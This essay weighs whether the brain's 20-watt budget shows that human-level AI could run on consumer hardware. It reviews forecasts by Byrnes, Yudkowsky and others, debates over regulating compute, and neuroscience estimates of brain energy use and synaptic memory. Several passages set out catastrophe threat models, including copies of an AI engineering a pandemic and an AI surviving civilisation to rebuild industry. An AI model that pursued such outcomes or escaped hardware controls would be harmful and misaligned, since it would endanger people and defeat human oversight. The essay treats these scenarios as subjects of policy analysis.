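# The human brain as an existence proof for low-power general intelligence

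## The argument and what it assumes

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly what a low-end laptop draws. On that power people learn languages, prove theorems and found companies. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) infer that a machine could do the same on as little. A few go further and expect that once researchers have good enough algorithms, a home computer or even a phone will match a human mind, including its capacity to do harm. The inference starts from an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by pointing to a case of it. How strongly the brain's example supports the prediction of a dangerous laptop depends on several further claims, which the short version of the argument leaves out.

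A watt measures the rate at which something uses energy. A brain running at 20 watts uses about half a kilowatt-hour a day, a few cents' worth of electricity. Its nerve cells, called neurons, signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which pass from one neuron to the next at junctions called synapses. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and many neuroscientists think they hold most of what a person has learned.

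Engineers often give a computer's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where each operation is one addition or multiplication. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called parameters, which people often compare to synapses. The machine that runs the network needs enough memory to hold those parameters.

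### Five premises, three conclusions

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The human brain achieves general intelligence on about 20 watts.
2. What matters in the brain is computation, and another substrate (another physical material, such as silicon) could perform it.
3. The operations that this computation requires, and the information that it has to store, fit a small device.
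4. Somebody can find the brain's algorithm, or one as good.
5. Human-level ability is enough to be dangerous.

"Human-level" means able to do the range of intellectual work that a capable person can, including learning new work, at about human speed.

Hardly anyone disputes that the brain runs on about 10 to 20 watts, but it is harder to say what that energy is used for. The premise about computation has philosophical opponents. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (2007) mentions the best known of them, John Searle, who holds that the idea of an intelligent non-biological machine is incoherent. That dispute matters less for an argument about danger, because a machine that only behaves as if it understood virology could do the same damage as one that understands it. The premise therefore requires only that silicon can reproduce what the brain does with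 information.

Three conclusions of rising strength hang on these premises, and it is easy to slide from one to the next.

The weakest claim is that some physical device can be generally intelligent on 20 watts. The brain is such a device, so even a firm sceptic about AI has to accept this claim.

The next claim is that engineers could build a silicon device that does the same on the same power. The brain is evidence for this claim but does not prove it. Silicon circuits would have to do the brain's useful operations with about as little energy as neurons use, or run an algorithm that needs fewer operations.

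The strongest conclusion concerns phones and laptops of the kind now sold. An engineer trying to establish the silicon claim may design a new chip for the purpose, but here the algorithm must fit the speed, memory and cooling of machines designed for other work. Phones are a harder case than laptops because they can sustain only a few watts, so a phone would have to run general intelligence on less power than the brain, the only known example.

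| Conclusion | What it needs besides the brain's 20 watts |
|---|---|
| Some physical device can be generally intelligent on 20 watts | Nothing |
| Engineers could build a silicon device that does so | Intelligence is a matter of computation; somebody can find the algorithm; the best silicon that anyone could design runs it within 20 watts |
| Phones and laptops of the kind now sold could do so | Intelligence is a matter of computation; somebody can find the algorithm; it fits the chips, memory and power of machines already in the shops |

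The premise about danger doesn't support any of these. It belongs to a later step, from "a laptop could do it" to "a laptop could be a threat".

A gaming PC, the machine that comes up most often in this debate, draws several hundred watts and falls outside the table. Nvidia rates its GeForce RTX 4090, a 2022 graphics card (GPU, a chip for fast parallel arithmetic), at 450 watts on its own, more than twenty times the power of a brain. If somebody showed that one such card can run a human-level AI, we would learn a great deal about who could own such an AI, but not that 20 watts of silicon is enough to run it.

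### Who has claimed what

The opinion that hardware stopped being the obstacle long ago predates the present worry about it. McCarthy, who named the field of artificial intelligence, gave this opinion in his guide for laymen, last revised in November 2007. He thought the computers of 30 years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them", though he noted that some people thought AI needed much faster computers as well as new ideas. The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer in about 1977, was around half a million times slower than an RTX 4090.

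McCarthy based his conclusion on a general principle rather than on measurements of the brain: whenever a program needs a great deal of computation to do as well as people, its designers have not understood the mechanisms that people use. In chess, his example, human players divide a position into parts and analyse those. Chess programs of the time analysed the board as a whole and compensated with thousands of times as much computation, or many millions in the case of IBM's Deep Blue. He expected that better understanding would allow human-level chess with far less computation. A weakness of this reasoning is that no success of brute force can count against it, since each one becomes further evidence of missing understanding. McCarthy also gave no date for human-level AI. He reported that most researchers believed it needed new fundamental ideas, and that nobody could therefore predict when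 it would arrive.

The boldest version comes from a written conversation in late 2021. Richard Ngo, who was working on AI governance, asked how much improvement people could get from existing hardware in a decade through better algorithms alone, and pointed to an OpenAI analysis that had found a 44-fold gain over seven years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, answered that a superintelligence could probably get "human-equivalent human-speed general intelligence on a 286", an Intel chip from 1982. He would not be surprised if the best human programmers could achieve was general intelligence on a home computer from 1995, but he did not know whether getting fairly close to that would take them a hundred years or a thousand.

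Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, went looking for a written justification of these remarks and knew of none. He thought the 286 claim doubtful on two counts. Merely touching every pixel of a live video feed a few times would exceed the chip's speed, and its 16 megabytes of addressable memory look too small for what a person needs to know. (Yudkowsky had allowed that the 286 might have poorer fine motor control.)

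Yudkowsky, who makes the most extreme claim about small hardware, did not derive it from the brain's 20 watts either. Earlier in the same conversation he had rejected the comparison on which the popular argument rests. He said that we know in detail how humans and AI systems use watts, and that the two quantities pass through so many different steps that they are "basically unanchored from each other". He took this as a warning against estimating an AI's computing needs from biology at all.

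Byrnes, who researches how brain-like AI might work and how to make it safe, uses the comparison to estimate how much hardware artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need. In January 2023 he gave a 75% probability that a single gaming PC of the time, with an RTX 4090, would be enough to run human-level AGI at human speed. He gave 85% to the weaker claim that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 would run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

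Both figures cover running the system but not training it. They apply about three years after the method has become widely known, when people have had time to make it efficient. Byrnes also sets a very high bar for "human-level", which is the ability to do innovative science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann.

Byrnes bases the 75% on how much computation the brain does, not how much power it uses. He treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on what an AGI needs and puts it at no more than about 10¹⁴ operations per second, close to the card's top speed. He also estimates that a person's stored knowledge would fit in the card's memory. He calls all of these Fermi estimates, meaning rough order-of-magnitude calculations. In June 2024 he raised the storage estimate from about 10 gigabytes to about 100 but left the probabilities unchanged.

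He lists ways his estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. First, researchers might miss some algorithmic principle that makes the brain efficient, and compensate with scale. He might also have misjudged memory, in which case an AGI might need 10 to 100 terabytes. Jacob Cannell, a persistent critic of the estimate, argued in the comments that the traffic between memory and processor would raise the requirement to around a hundred such cards. A hundred cards draw about 45 kilowatts. If Cannell is right, a gaming PC would not be enough, though a small company could still afford the machine.

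When Cannell brought up the brain's energy efficiency, Byrnes replied that he did not see why it mattered. If silicon needed a thousand times the brain's power to do the same work, the electricity would cost about $2 an hour, which Byrnes thinks people would barely notice. I think this is right if the concern is what AI can do and who can afford it. It also means that the best-developed argument that dangerous AI could run on small machines can hold even if silicon is far less efficient than the brain.

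Other forecasters expect human-level AI to need much more computing power. In March 2019, the physicist Anthony Aguirre asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to assume that by 2075 there would be a full brain emulation, an AI that passes a strong Turing test, or a system at parity with human intelligence. They were to estimate the computing speed such a system would need to think at about human pace (*How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*). When Byrnes looked, the median forecast from 108 people was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about the output of 3,600 RTX 4090s. He thinks that is at least 3,000 times too high.

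The forecasters disagree widely, which the median alone doesn't show. By about September 2024, 122 of them had given estimates on the Metaculus page *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability...* The median was 1.6 × 10¹⁷, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 6.8 × 10¹⁴, which eight gaming cards could supply, to 4.3 × 10¹⁹, which would take half a million.

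Byrnes found only one specific argument for a high figure in the discussion there. It came from Aguirre himself, who would be surprised if evolution had not brought neurons close to the physical limits of efficient computation. Otherwise, Byrnes had to guess at the forecasters' reasons. They may have assumed that there would be no important new algorithms, or they may have had a lower standard in mind than von Neumann, one that a huge and wasteful language model could meet. In the second case, the two estimates might not conflict, because they would be for different machines.

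In June 2025 Byrnes repeated his guess and added that one consumer gaming GPU would probably also be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. He said this would take a kind of AI that nobody has invented yet, one that works more like the human cortex than like today's language models. He cited the 2023 essay for the hardware figure, so his claim about training rests on much the same evidence as his original guess.

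### Why the size of the machine matters

If human-level AI needs thousands of specialised chips in one building, governments could regulate it through its hardware, because data centres are large and few and a handful of firms make the chips. Ngo called tracking and limiting computing power a promising way to influence how AI develops, and compared it with nuclear arms control, which became practical once people knew how enrichment works.

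Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He thought governments that controlled all the chips for training neural networks might keep a dangerous technology locked up for seven years, even as better software cut the hardware requirement 44-fold. He worried about a change of method as large as the arrival of deep learning, after which the great powers would have to "lock down on individual GPUs". Unlike uranium, a computer can become more powerful when someone has a new idea.

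Byrnes notes that people had bought about 130,000 RTX 4090 graphics cards by early 2023, and that most of the buyers were apparently individuals with gaming PCs. If one card is enough, he writes, the technology will be "abundant and ungovernable" unless states resort to something like totalitarian surveillance. He adds that the conclusion is the same if a tiny fraction of a card is enough. The policy worry therefore requires only that the technology run on a consumer machine. The machine doesn't have to run on 20 watts, and the claim about phones and laptops is stronger than it needs to be.

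*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* sorts real computers by how safe they seem, to estimate how low a limit on hardware would have to be. It rates the Commodore 64, a home computer from the 1980s, as almost certainly safe because its 64 kilobytes of memory could not hold an ordinary person's vocabulary of 20,000 words without compression. It rates the Cray-1 as probably safe, partly because programmers have had that much power on their desks since the late 1990s and no AGI has resulted. It rates any of the world's ten fastest supercomputers as almost certainly dangerous. These supercomputers are more than a trillion times as powerful as the Commodore, and most of the world's useful computers fall somewhere between the two.

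Clustering makes the problem worse because people can wire small computers together into a large one. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* therefore proposes setting any legal limit about a thousand times below the level believed dangerous. It puts that level at Watson, IBM's quiz-playing machine of 2011, which ran at about the speed of a single RTX 4090. A thousandth of Watson's speed is about that of six Raspberry Pi 4Bs, hobbyist computers the size of a bank card. For desktop computers, the essay recommends a stricter limit, with each substantially less powerful than a single Pi 4B. Its judgments about particular machines are guesswork, but the same calculation works for any assumed danger level.

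Byrnes takes seriously the possibility of regulating the training of AI systems instead of their use. Training a large language model takes vastly more computation than using it for a while, so even if the finished system ran on a home computer, only a few firms might be able to make one, and a government could monitor them. But Byrnes argues that the finished parameters will leak sooner or later, and that anyone who has them can retrain the system for new purposes at a small fraction of the original cost.

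Byrnes also doubts that training an AI will continue to take so much more computation than running it. A human brain does about twenty times as much computation in growing up to age twenty as it does in one year of work as an engineer. He quotes an estimate from the analyst Holden Karnofsky that the comparable ratio for AI might be several hundred million. Byrnes says he has no good explanation for the difference. If machines can also achieve the lower ratio, training AI would be as hard to control as running it. In 2025 he came to expect this outcome.

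If better algorithms were about to put dangerous systems on home computers, governments could restrict the research or stop chips from improving. Such restrictions might work against an industry that needs giant data centres, but Byrnes expects the decisive ideas to come from people who experiment with toy models and publish the results freely, and he regards regulating them as close to hopeless.

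Small machines would also matter because their low power use bears on some accounts of AI catastrophe. In these accounts, a system outlives human civilisation and rebuilds industry with salvaged parts, starting from a server, a solar cell and one robot body. Byrnes finds this plausible if the server is modest, but concedes that it would basically not work if each robot needed 10,000 high-end GPUs.

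### Is human-level ability dangerous?

Taken literally, the last premise looks false, or at least incomplete, because about eight billion human brains already run on 20 watts each and the world has survived them. One more mind of ordinary ability, running on a laptop without hands or money, would add little to the world's dangers.

Two things can repair the premise. The first is that Byrnes has in mind systems far more capable than an average person. He judges that one or a few systems able to do original science at von Neumann's level could probably arrange the manufacture and release of a new deadly pandemic. He does not work through the laboratories, materials and helpers this would need, so the judgement deserves less confidence than his hardware estimates. The second is copying. Raising a scientist takes decades, but anybody can copy a program in minutes, and if one gaming card is enough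 to run it, the cards sold by early 2023 could have run 130,000 copies. Copies also share the original's aims, whereas eight billion people mostly keep one another in check.

A different objection accepts all this but holds that the size of the smallest sufficient machine has little practical importance, because larger systems will nearly always be more capable than smaller ones. If a gaming PC can run a human-level mind, a data centre can run one far beyond it. On this view, what counts is the balance between careless individuals and the large, hopefully responsible organisations that own the data centres.

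Byrnes replies that some harms depend on absolute ability. Whether an AI can make a pandemic depends on the AI, the biology and the available equipment, and a more intelligent AI elsewhere changes this only if somebody uses it for defence, in time and at sufficient scale. He doubts this would happen, because coordination might fail, attack might be easier than defence, or the owners might not try. He compares the problem to research that makes viruses more dangerous, which intelligent people and powerful institutions have failed to ban, in some cases because they did not try. A variant of the objection is that the first human-level systems will need the largest clusters in existence, so capable AI helpers will be available to advise us by the time small systems appear. Byrnes answers that a small group might well find the new method first, and that having helpers later is no reason to put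 off thinking about the problem now.

The reply works best for harms that need to succeed only once and that spread faster than anyone can respond, which is why pandemics come up so often. It is weaker when an attacker has to beat a defender. A home-made AI that tried to break into a bank would be up against the bank's own systems, running on far more hardware, and the outcome would depend more on who had the largest machine than on the smallest machine that can do the job.

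## Where the brain's twenty watts go

Physiologists work out how much power the brain uses by measuring how much oxygen it takes from the blood. BioNumbers' *Average rate of oxygen consumption of the brain* gives the neuroscientist Louis Sokoloff's standard result of 3.5 millilitres of oxygen a minute for every 100 grams of tissue. An average brain weighs about 1,400 grams, so it uses 49 millilitres a minute. Nearly all of this oxygen is used to burn glucose, which releases about 21 joules for each millilitre of oxygen, or 17 watts for the whole brain.

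Measuring the brain's glucose use gives a slightly higher estimate. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) cites a median of 77 milligrams a minute for young adults. This would supply 20 watts if the brain burned all of it, but a small part is used to make other molecules. A cruder estimate, also about 20 watts, starts from the whole body, which uses about 100 watts at rest. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) puts the brain's share at 20%, although the brain makes up only 2% of the body's weight.

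Some published figures are much lower than twenty watts. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) gives 9.6 watts for the human brain because it counts only the energy that cells can use, which is 1,235 of the 2,801 kilojoules in each mole of glucose. Counting all the energy in the glucose would raise the figure to about 22 watts. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) uses 12 watts, near the bottom of the usual range.

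There is a case for the lower count. A laptop's 20 watts exclude the energy lost as heat when a power station burns gas to supply them, while the brain's 20 watts include the similar loss from burning sugar. Usable energy is therefore arguably the better basis for comparison, and by that measure the brain needs 10 watts or less. This makes the existence proof a little more impressive and brings the brain's power use closer to a phone's.

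### From sugar to ion pumps

Cells burn glucose to make adenosine triphosphate (ATP), a small molecule that carries energy around the cell. One molecule of glucose yields about 30 molecules of ATP. Neurons use a large part of their ATP to pump ions (charged atoms) across their membranes.

The pumps push sodium out of the cell and bring potassium in. This leaves the inside with little sodium and a negative voltage, so sodium tends to flow back in. When a neuron fires, channels in its membrane open for about a thousandth of a second and sodium rushes in, which produces the spike. At a synapse, the spike triggers the release of a chemical transmitter, usually glutamate, which opens channels in the next neuron and lets sodium in there as well. The inflow itself takes no energy, but the pumps then use energy to drive the sodium out against both the voltage and the difference in concentration.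 *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) uses a rate of one ATP molecule for every three sodium ions pumped out.

The total is large because neurons have so much membrane. By Lennie's figures, an average neuron in the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, has ten centimetres of axon (the fibre that carries its output) within the cortex alone, a centimetre of dendrites (the branches that receive input) and 17,500 synapses. A spike has to recharge each stretch of the axon in turn, and then about half the synapses pass it on. Lennie estimates that one spike uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP. Slightly more than half of this drives currents in the receiving neurons, and a third sends the spike along the axon. Sodium also leaks into a neuron while it is silent, so the neuron has to pump it out continuously.

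Spikes use so much energy that it makes sense for neurons to fire rarely. In Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?*, the neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey explains that the brain evolved to send as much information as possible per molecule of ATP, which favours fewer than 10 spikes a second. If energy didn't matter, a neuron would transmit the most information at about 250 spikes a second. Real neurons average about 4. The brain therefore uses little power partly because its components are slow, a tradeoff that the designer of a machine with mains power doesn't have to make.

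### Why the energy budgets disagree

Researchers have to estimate how the brain divides its energy because they can't measure what a single synapse uses in a working human brain. In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) made such an estimate for rodent grey matter, the tissue that contains the neurons' cell bodies and most of their synapses. They calculated how many ions cross the membrane in each kind of event, how often the events happen, and how much ATP it takes to pump the ions back. They estimated that spikes used 47% of the energy for signalling, currents in the receiving neurons 34%, maintaining the resting voltage 13%, and recycling glutamate 3%.

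Attwell and Laughlin overestimated the share of energy that goes to spikes. During a spike, potassium flows out while sodium is still flowing in, which cancels part of the effect and wastes energy. They assumed that this overlap makes a neuron take in four times as much sodium as it needs, based on measurements from the giant axon of the squid. Later recordings from mammalian cortex gave a factor of only 1.24. When Howarth and colleagues used the new factor, spikes fell to 21% of signalling energy and the currents in receiving neurons rose to 50%. Their total budget, including a quarter for other cell maintenance, is 27 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, while measurements in rats range from 33 to 50. They think the shortfall most likely comes from the maintenance figure, for which published estimates run from 25% to 50%.

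Lennie worked from the top down, starting with the human cortex's measured glucose use and the finding that blocking the sodium pump with a drug cuts the brain's consumption by about half. He therefore attributed half the energy to pumping and the rest to jobs unrelated to electrical signals, such as transporting materials along axons. Maintaining the resting voltage of neurons took 28% of the total, and doing the same for glia, the cells that support neurons, took another 10%. That left 13% for spikes and everything they set off, enough for each neuron to fire about once every six seconds.

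The 13% is what remains after subtracting several larger numbers, so a modest error in any of them would change it a lot. Lennie tested this with assumptions that all lowered the energy per spike or raised the energy available, and the sustainable rate rose to almost one spike a second, still well below the four a second that Howarth and colleagues assume for rats. At Lennie's estimate of the energy per spike, four spikes a second would use about three times the human cortex's entire energy supply. He took the energy needed to send a spike from Attwell and Laughlin, so his estimate includes the squid error, but correcting that lowers the energy per spike by only about a quarter. Either human neurons fire much less often than rats' do, or their spikes use less energy than he thought.

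A 2018 budget, which Jamadar and colleagues reproduce, attributes about 70% of grey matter's energy use to signalling and about 30% to other upkeep. Part of its disagreement with Lennie is about labels. In the 2018 budget, maintaining the resting voltage counts as upkeep, whereas Attwell and Laughlin, and Howarth and colleagues, count it as signalling. The table shows the budgets in the same three categories, as shares of total energy use. For the two rodent budgets, a quarter of the total is assumed to go to other upkeep.

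| Budget | Tissue | Spikes and synapses | Resting voltage | Other upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attwell and Laughlin | Rodent grey matter | about 65% | about 10% | 25% |
| Lennie | Human cortex | 13% | 38% | about 49% |
| Howarth and colleagues | Rat cerebral cortex | 60% | 15% | 25% |
| 2018 budget | Grey matter | 70% | 20% | 11% |
| 2018 budget | White matter | 18% | 58% | 24% |

The two estimates still differ if maintaining the resting voltage counts as information processing. Lennie's share rises to 51% and the 2018 budget's to 90%. There is a good case for counting it, because a neuron can't fire if its resting voltage has run down. A computer chip also draws some current just to stay ready. White matter, which is mainly long-distance axons, spends most of its energy on staying ready.

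"Other upkeep" may also do more for intelligence than the name suggests. *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* (Engl, Jolivet et al., 2016) blocked one maintenance process at a time in slices of young rat brain and measured how far oxygen use fell. Rebuilding actin and microtubules, two parts of the cells' internal skeleton, accounted for 25% and 22% of oxygen use. Making fats accounted for 18%, and making proteins for little. Actin also gives synapses their shape, so some of this upkeep may help preserve memories. These shares may not hold for adult brains, since a growing brain probably uses more energy for construction.

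Tonielli, Lupo and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency*, estimated how much energy the brain uses to keep memories, so that they could express the energy use of a simulated spiking network in ATP. They estimated that synaptic structures make up about 89% of a cortical neuron's membrane and assigned them the same share of the energy used for resting and maintenance. This gives about 36% of the energy of cortical grey matter for preserving synapses. Membrane area is a rough guide to energy use, and they offer the result as a starting value for modellers. If it is even roughly right, a large part of the brain's power goes to storing memories in living tissue, whereas a flash drive keeps its contents without power.

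### A tenth of a watt for computation

Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, asked how much of the cortex's energy goes to computing and how much to communicating the results. The answer depends on how the two are defined. *Brain power*, Balasubramanian's (2021) commentary on their work, describes communication as moving information without changing it, as the optic nerve does when it carries signals from the eye, and computation as turning inputs into a different output. Levy and Calvert treat each neuron as making a small estimate or prediction from its inputs, which it expresses in the time between its spikes. They count the spikes themselves and the release of neurotransmitter as communication.

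They also leave out energy that never becomes ATP. Tonielli and colleagues start with 17 watts of glucose. About 11% of it is not oxidised and 8.9 watts become heat, which leaves 6.2 watts of ATP. The cortex's grey matter gets 3.1 watts of this and white matter 1.85. Levy and Calvert assign 3.5 watts to long-distance communication and only 0.1 watts to computation in the cortex. About a quarter of cortical power goes to growing and modifying synapses.

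A neuron can't compute anything until it receives signals from other neurons, and its output is useless until it reaches the neurons that depend on it. Without that communication, the 16 billion neurons of the cortex would each compute in isolation. The tenth of a watt that the brain uses for computing therefore doesn't show that a human mind could run on a phone.

The same accounting makes ordinary computers seem to need just as little power. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a 2026 paper on networks that imitate dendrites, quotes figures for modern hardware from a review by Dally and colleagues. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule), whereas fetching them from memory can take 64,000 times as much. If a 20-watt laptop fetched new numbers for every addition at that ratio, its adders would run on about a third of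 a milliwatt. Real programs fetch less often because they reuse numbers already on the chip, but the adders' consumption still isn't a sensible measure of the power a laptop needs.

The tenth of a watt also depends on how computation is defined. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) had earlier defined it more narrowly and found that communication used 99.998% of the energy, which makes computation's share about a thousand times smaller than in Levy and Calvert's audit. A broader definition might count all the currents in receiving neurons as computation, since that is where inputs combine. These currents use more than a watt if the human cortex divides its energy as Howarth and colleagues think a rat's does.

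*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which measures the computing power of civilisations in units of human brains, counts synaptic events as floating-point operations and then adjusts for the roughly 95% of neural energy that goes to communication. The adjustment is hard to justify, because a synapse does the same arithmetic however much energy the axon leading to it uses. The paper's counts of brains are meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten, so its broad conclusions may still hold.

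The useful figure in Levy and Calvert's audit for the argument about small machines is the 3.5 watts the brain uses to send signals. If they are right, most of the brain's work is moving information, and an engineer who wants to match it has to move a comparable amount with as little energy, or find an algorithm that moves less. The 3.5 watts is the power needed to send signals by letting sodium through membranes and pumping it out again, so it is not a minimum for every substrate. Silicon sends signals differently, and the energy it needs depends on the design of the chip.

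### What hard thinking adds

Another way to isolate the energy that intelligence uses is to compare a brain that is working hard with one at rest. Jamadar and colleagues reviewed studies that did this by using brain scanners to track glucose use and blood flow. They concluded that demanding, goal-directed tasks add only about 5%, or less than one watt, to the brain's resting energy use. *The restless brain*, a 2015 paper, credits Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues with a version of this finding more than 50 years earlier.

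The 5% is an average over the whole brain, and local changes can be much larger. Lennie reports that glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50% when people go from darkness or closed eyes to viewing a rich, flickering image. During tasks, scans show a weaker signal in the default mode network, a group of regions that are most active when people rest or let their minds wander. But this signal depends on blood oxygen and is only an indirect guide to energy use, so it doesn't establish that these regions use less energy and offset increases elsewhere.

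Blazey, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Task-evoked deactivations*, measured the blood-oxygen signal and glucose use at the same time in 22 adults aged 65 to 78. The participants rested, pressed a button when a checkerboard appeared, or thought of words that began with three given letters. Where the blood-oxygen signal fell, glucose use did not fall and typically rose. So, at least in these older adults, the small total is not explained by some regions using less energy while others use more.

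One reading of the 5% is that thinking takes little energy, and that most of the brain's energy goes to keeping cells alive and running the body, neither of which a computer has to do. Jordan Theriault, a neuroscientist who spoke to Quanta Magazine, says the brain uses most of its energy to manage the body, coordinate its organs and find its way through a complicated environment. A machine without a body might do the thinking on about a watt, which a phone can supply.

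The comparison behind this reading has a weakness, because people who lie in a scanner with nothing to do are still awake and thinking. They remember, plan, worry and follow what they hear, so subtracting the brain's energy use at rest from its use during a task removes most of the thinking. The 5% is only the extra energy the brain uses to do what an experimenter asks.

Several findings suggest that resting activity also helps the brain perform tasks. Jamadar and colleagues cite analyses in which a brain with much sparser background activity would save energy but respond slowly when a task began. Because a real brain's neurons are already close to firing, it can switch activities quickly and with little extra energy. In the experiments they describe, energy use and connections between regions changed most when people began an easy task, and changed only slightly more when the task became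 harder.

Studies of anaesthesia suggest how much of the brain's energy use depends on this activity. Tonielli and colleagues cite measurements showing that a brain anaesthetised to the point of electrical silence still used at least 40% as much ATP as under mild anaesthesia. At most 60% therefore depended on activity, and a brain without that activity doesn't think. *Energetic cost of brain functional connectivity* uses a different method and attributes 70% of glucose use to spontaneous activity and 30% to basic metabolism. Both activity shares are many times larger than 5%, and they are probably closer to the share needed to sustain a mind that can take on a task.

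Using less energy on signals can also make a brain work less well. *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (2021) reports that when mice go short of food, neurons in their visual cortex use less energy, but each one responds to a 32% wider range of line angles, and the mice become worse at fine visual discrimination. Because the experiment concerns vision in mice, it can't show how much energy a human brain could save before reasoning suffers.

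It is still unclear how much of the brain's background activity an intelligence without a body could drop. Managing a body must account for some of it. But Theriault also speculates that most of the resting energy goes to prediction, because the brain needs a detailed model of the surroundings and of what is likely to happen next to look after the body efficiently. If so, a designer can't just subtract the energy used to look after the body, because people use the same kind of model to plan and solve problems.

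## Synapse counts and the memory of phones and laptops

To match a person, a machine has to store what the person knows and compute fast enough to use it. The quickest way to estimate the memory required is to count synapses. Estimates for the human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. An often-quoted measurement puts the capacity of each synapse at 4.7 bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and eight bits make a byte, so the total is 59 to 590 terabytes (TB, trillions of bytes).

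No phone or laptop has nearly as many bytes of memory as the brain has synapses. Phones usually have 8 to 16 gigabytes (GB, billions of bytes) of working memory, the fast memory that feeds the processor. Laptops usually have 16 to 32 GB, and a few expensive ones have 128 GB. Both also keep files in slower flash storage, up to about 2 TB in a phone and 8 TB in a laptop. Even the low synapse count is about 5,000 times the working memory of a 12 GB phone.

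Progress on working memory (RAM) has also stalled. Since late 2025, chipmakers have favoured memory for AI data centres, and ordinary memory has become scarce and expensive. Phone and laptop makers have had to raise prices or limit memory, especially in cheaper models.

If the synapse count were the right measure of the memory needed for general intelligence, phones and laptops would have too little, though large companies could still afford the hardware. An engineer who commented on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* allowed one byte per synapse and arrived at 68 TB. He estimated that this would take about 960 data-centre graphics cards, costing about $24 million.

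### Measuring the bits in a synapse

The 4.7-bit figure comes from rat brains. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) used a synapse's size as a proxy for its strength, since the two are closely related. They reconstructed a tiny block of the hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories, from electron microscope images of very thin slices, and looked for places where one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses in such a pair have received the same spikes and been exposed to the same activity in the receiving neuron. If experience sets a synapse's strength, the two should be the same size, and any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets that strength.

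In 17 such pairs, from three rats, the sizes matched closely. The standard deviation within a typical pair was about 8% of the pair's average volume, whereas the largest synapses in the tissue had 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues then calculated how many different sizes an observer could tell apart across that range while judging correctly 69% of the time, a common threshold in studies of perception. Each size has to be about 17% larger than the one before, so the number of sizes is

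log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26,

and one choice among 26 possibilities carries log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits.

A single spike can't convey a synapse's strength this precisely, because synapses often release no transmitter when a spike arrives. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse would have to average its input over at least several seconds, and in some cases more than 20 minutes, to set its size this precisely.

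The figure has held up fairly well for this part of the hippocampus. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024), Samavat, Bartol and colleagues sorted the same synapses into bins and found 24 distinguishable sizes. These would carry 4.59 bits if they were equally common, but carry 4.1 bits at their actual frequencies. The older method was sensitive to outliers. Adding one very large synapse from an earlier study would have raised its count from 26 sizes to 39, but its estimate only from 4.7 bits to 5.3, because the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the count.

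Other parts of the brain give lower figures. Bromer, Bartol and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term potentiation expands information content of hippocampal dentate gyrus synapses*, applied the 2015 method to a neighbouring part of the hippocampus and got 2.7 bits. Half an hour after electrical stimulation had strengthened the synapses, the figure was 3.7 bits. The 2.7-bit figure may be too high, because paired synapses in the unstimulated tissue were no more alike than synapses paired at random, so there was no sign that shared experience had set their sizes. The method still gives a positive number of bits in that case because it compares the spread within pairs with the full range of sizes. For the same region, *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* gives 2 bits, using the newer method.

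The cortex matters more than the hippocampus for estimating the brain's total memory, since it holds most of what a person knows. In *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022) mapped 1,960 synapses among neurons of one type in a mouse's visual cortex. The synapses' sizes fitted a model that combines two states, "small" and "large", with continuous variation. Where one neuron formed two synapses onto another, both were usually in the same state, but their continuous variations were unrelated.

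Dorkenwald and colleagues suspect that much of the continuous part is random fluctuation. If so, only the switch between the two states records what the two neurons have done together. About 23% of the synapses were in the large state, so the switch carries about 0.8 bits per synapse. At that rate, 100 trillion synapses would hold about 10 TB instead of 59 TB. This estimate may not apply to all synapses, because the two states were no longer visible when the researchers included synapses from neurons of unknown type. They also say the continuous part might record learning in a small stretch of dendrite.

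More distinguishable strengths don't necessarily mean more memory, either. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculated that synapses limited to a few strengths can store about as much as synapses with unlimited, continuous ones when each neuron has roughly as many synapses as in real brains. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that counting the possible states of a synapse gives the information available to an ideal observer who can inspect each one directly, whereas a brain can use only what it can retrieve through the firing of its neurons, which may be much less.

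Neurons also grow new synapses and lose old ones, so which neurons are connected can store information that a count of strengths leaves out. *Cellular computation and cognition* illustrates how uncertain this contribution is. A table of every possible connection among 10 billion cortical neurons would have 10²⁰ entries of one bit each, or more than 12 million TB, but neurons could never form most of those connections. If each neuron could connect to or disconnect from just ten others, the total would be 10¹¹ bits, or 12.5 GB.

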